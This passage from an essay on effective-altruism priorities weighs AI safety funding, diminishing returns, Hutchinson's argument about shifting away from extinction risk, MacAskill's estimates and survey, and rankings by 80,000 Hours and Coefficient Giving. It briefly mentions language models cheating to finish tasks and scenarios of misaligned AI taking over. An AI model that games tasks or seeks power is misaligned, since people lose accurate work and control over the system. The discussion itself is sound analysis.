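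Spending on AI safety has also grown very quickly. Greaves and MacAskill reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spent less than $30 million a year on AI safety and policy. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation says it expects to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, a thirtyfold increase would reduce the restricted estimate from 100 lives per $100 to about 3, still more than a hundred times as many as malaria nets save. This assumption might exaggerate the fall, because researchers now have much more capable systems to study and fewer years may remain in which to influence them.

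Diminishing returns matter more when a donor compares causes within AI. In a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill guessed that people in effective altruism and AI safety put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing small groups from using AI to seize power. If both causes have the same kind of diminishing returns, an extra dollar spent on preventing such seizures does 10 to 100 times as much good, unless AI safety is more important or easier to improve. The current split would be right only if AI safety deserved 10 to 100 times as much.

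The pattern is similar for staff numbers. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while many other AI risks have only tens of people each. These estimates are rough. A field can also be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, so neglect is a good reason to investigate a cause but doesn't show that funding it would achieve anything.

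### The move away from extinction

Hutchinson thinks longtermists' priorities have changed a lot. A decade ago, she writes, they often focused on events that would kill everyone. Now they more often worry about outcomes that people would survive, such as a small group taking permanent control. This puzzles her because extinction seems the clearest example of an event with permanent effects, while most attempts to change the distant future have failed.

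One reason Hutchinson gives is that alignment looks more promising than it did. Ten years ago, it seemed possible that AI systems would not understand human goals at all. Today's language models can often tell what someone wants from a short, vague request, and their failures are usually easy to understand, such as cheating to finish a task. This is encouraging, but a system can understand human goals without sharing them. Hutchinson also points out that more people work on alignment now, so each additional person may achieve less.

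Her other reasons include the state of American government, which she considers unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than longtermists might have expected. She now gives somewhat more priority to risks other than extinction, but worries that she is partly following the mood of her community.

Some measures would help against both kinds of risk. Hutchinson mentions protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and pausing AI development. A donor has to choose between the risks when funding more specialised work. Preventing AI-assisted bioweapons, for example, mostly reduces the risk of extinction.

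Commenters disagreed about the trend and about whether extinction is special. Tobias Häberli remembered more discussion of positive visions of the future a decade ago and thought the focus on extinction was strongest two or three years ago. Ben Millwood noted that people often expect space settlement to make civilisation's survival permanent. He argued that if it does, it might also preserve ideas and social structures.

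### MacAskill's two figures and his survey

Two probabilities in MacAskill's comment support shifting priority away from preventing extinction. He gave a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that an event by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. He added that the second figure should be lower for events with predictable effects, but not by enough to change his view.

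The priority also depends on the size of each event's effect, and the two may differ greatly. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing all the future's value and a 50% chance of a lasting change to it. Their expected effects are equal if the change raises or lowers that value by 2% on average. If the average is 10%, the lasting change has five times the expected effect of the loss. A donor would also need to know how far money could change either probability.

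The figures are also not evidence against working on alignment, because MacAskill expects a misaligned AI to settle the stars, so most AI takeovers would count towards his figure of more than 50%. The figure of less than 1% depends on his belief that another species able to build advanced technology would probably evolve if a pandemic killed all humans. Someone who doubts this should give extinction more weight.

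The survey that MacAskill reported in the same comment asked where to send one highly capable person who could work productively on anything. The 16 respondents gave this collective ranking:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned, power-seeking AI
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with governance after human-level AI
5. Biorisk
6. The character of AI systems
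7. AI wellbeing and rights
8. Acausal trade, meaning cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other
9. Space governance

The sample was tiny, and respondents chose whether to fill in the form. Asked where to send one extra person, they might choose concentrated power because so few people work on it, even if they thought misaligned AI was the greater danger. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the causes are, so first and second place could be almost equal. The survey is therefore weak evidence about longtermists in general, and it gives no estimate of how much work on any cause achieves.

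### How advisers and funders rank causes now

In 2016, 80,000 Hours judged AI risk to be over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. That ratio is far smaller than the forty trillion to one in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate.

In March 2026, 80,000 Hours still ranked misaligned AI first, followed by people using AI to seize power and then catastrophic pandemics. Newer problems such as digital minds, the gradual loss of human control and space governance came next. War between great powers, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change ranked lower. The organisation was sure some of this order was wrong. It has stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI, so its views on those rest mainly on older research.

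80,000 Hours added power grabs to its list of the most pressing problems in June 2025. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it said that working on them might be even more important than working on AI takeover, given how few people do, but that the problem might also turn out to be less pressing than it seemed. It removed improving institutional decision-making at the same time because it wanted to separate problems from general ways of solving them, not because it had judged that institutions can wait for superintelligence. It still considered the topic very important.

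80,000 Hours doesn't need the bottleneck claim to argue for putting AI first. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* argues that AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields, which could transform society quickly and create several severe dangers at once. This argument doesn't assume that one system will rule or that every outcome is either worthless or near-best, so 80,000 Hours can list power grabs and digital minds alongside alignment.

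80,000 Hours also explains how different assumptions would change its ranking. Factory farming and global health would rise if it rejected its views about AI, catastrophic risks, future generations and speculative projects. If it also gave no weight to animals, global health might come first. But if it cared only about people alive today and still expected human-level AI by 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top.

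Coefficient Giving has spread its money more widely than it would if it followed the bottleneck claim strictly. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). The table shows how much it committed to AI and biosecurity.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
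| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

Coefficient Giving gave AI between five and six times as much as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. A donor who took Greaves and MacAskill's estimates literally would value AI safety 5,000 times as highly per dollar as biosecurity, and would fund biosecurity only once diminishing returns had removed that advantage. Coefficient Giving's split makes more sense if the two causes are much closer in value, or if the foundation doubts that anyone can compare them so precisely. We can't tell which from the amounts, because a foundation's spending also depends on its funders' wishes and on how many good applicants it can find.

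AI has also changed how the foundation approaches global health. *Funding Opportunity* (Arizona State University, June 2026) advertised a $10–30 million Coefficient Giving programme on health and wellbeing as AI transforms society. The programme pays for research and policy work, with particular attention to poorer countries, and doesn't focus on building new medical tools. A donor who thinks that most influence on the far future fades could still support it to help people alive today.
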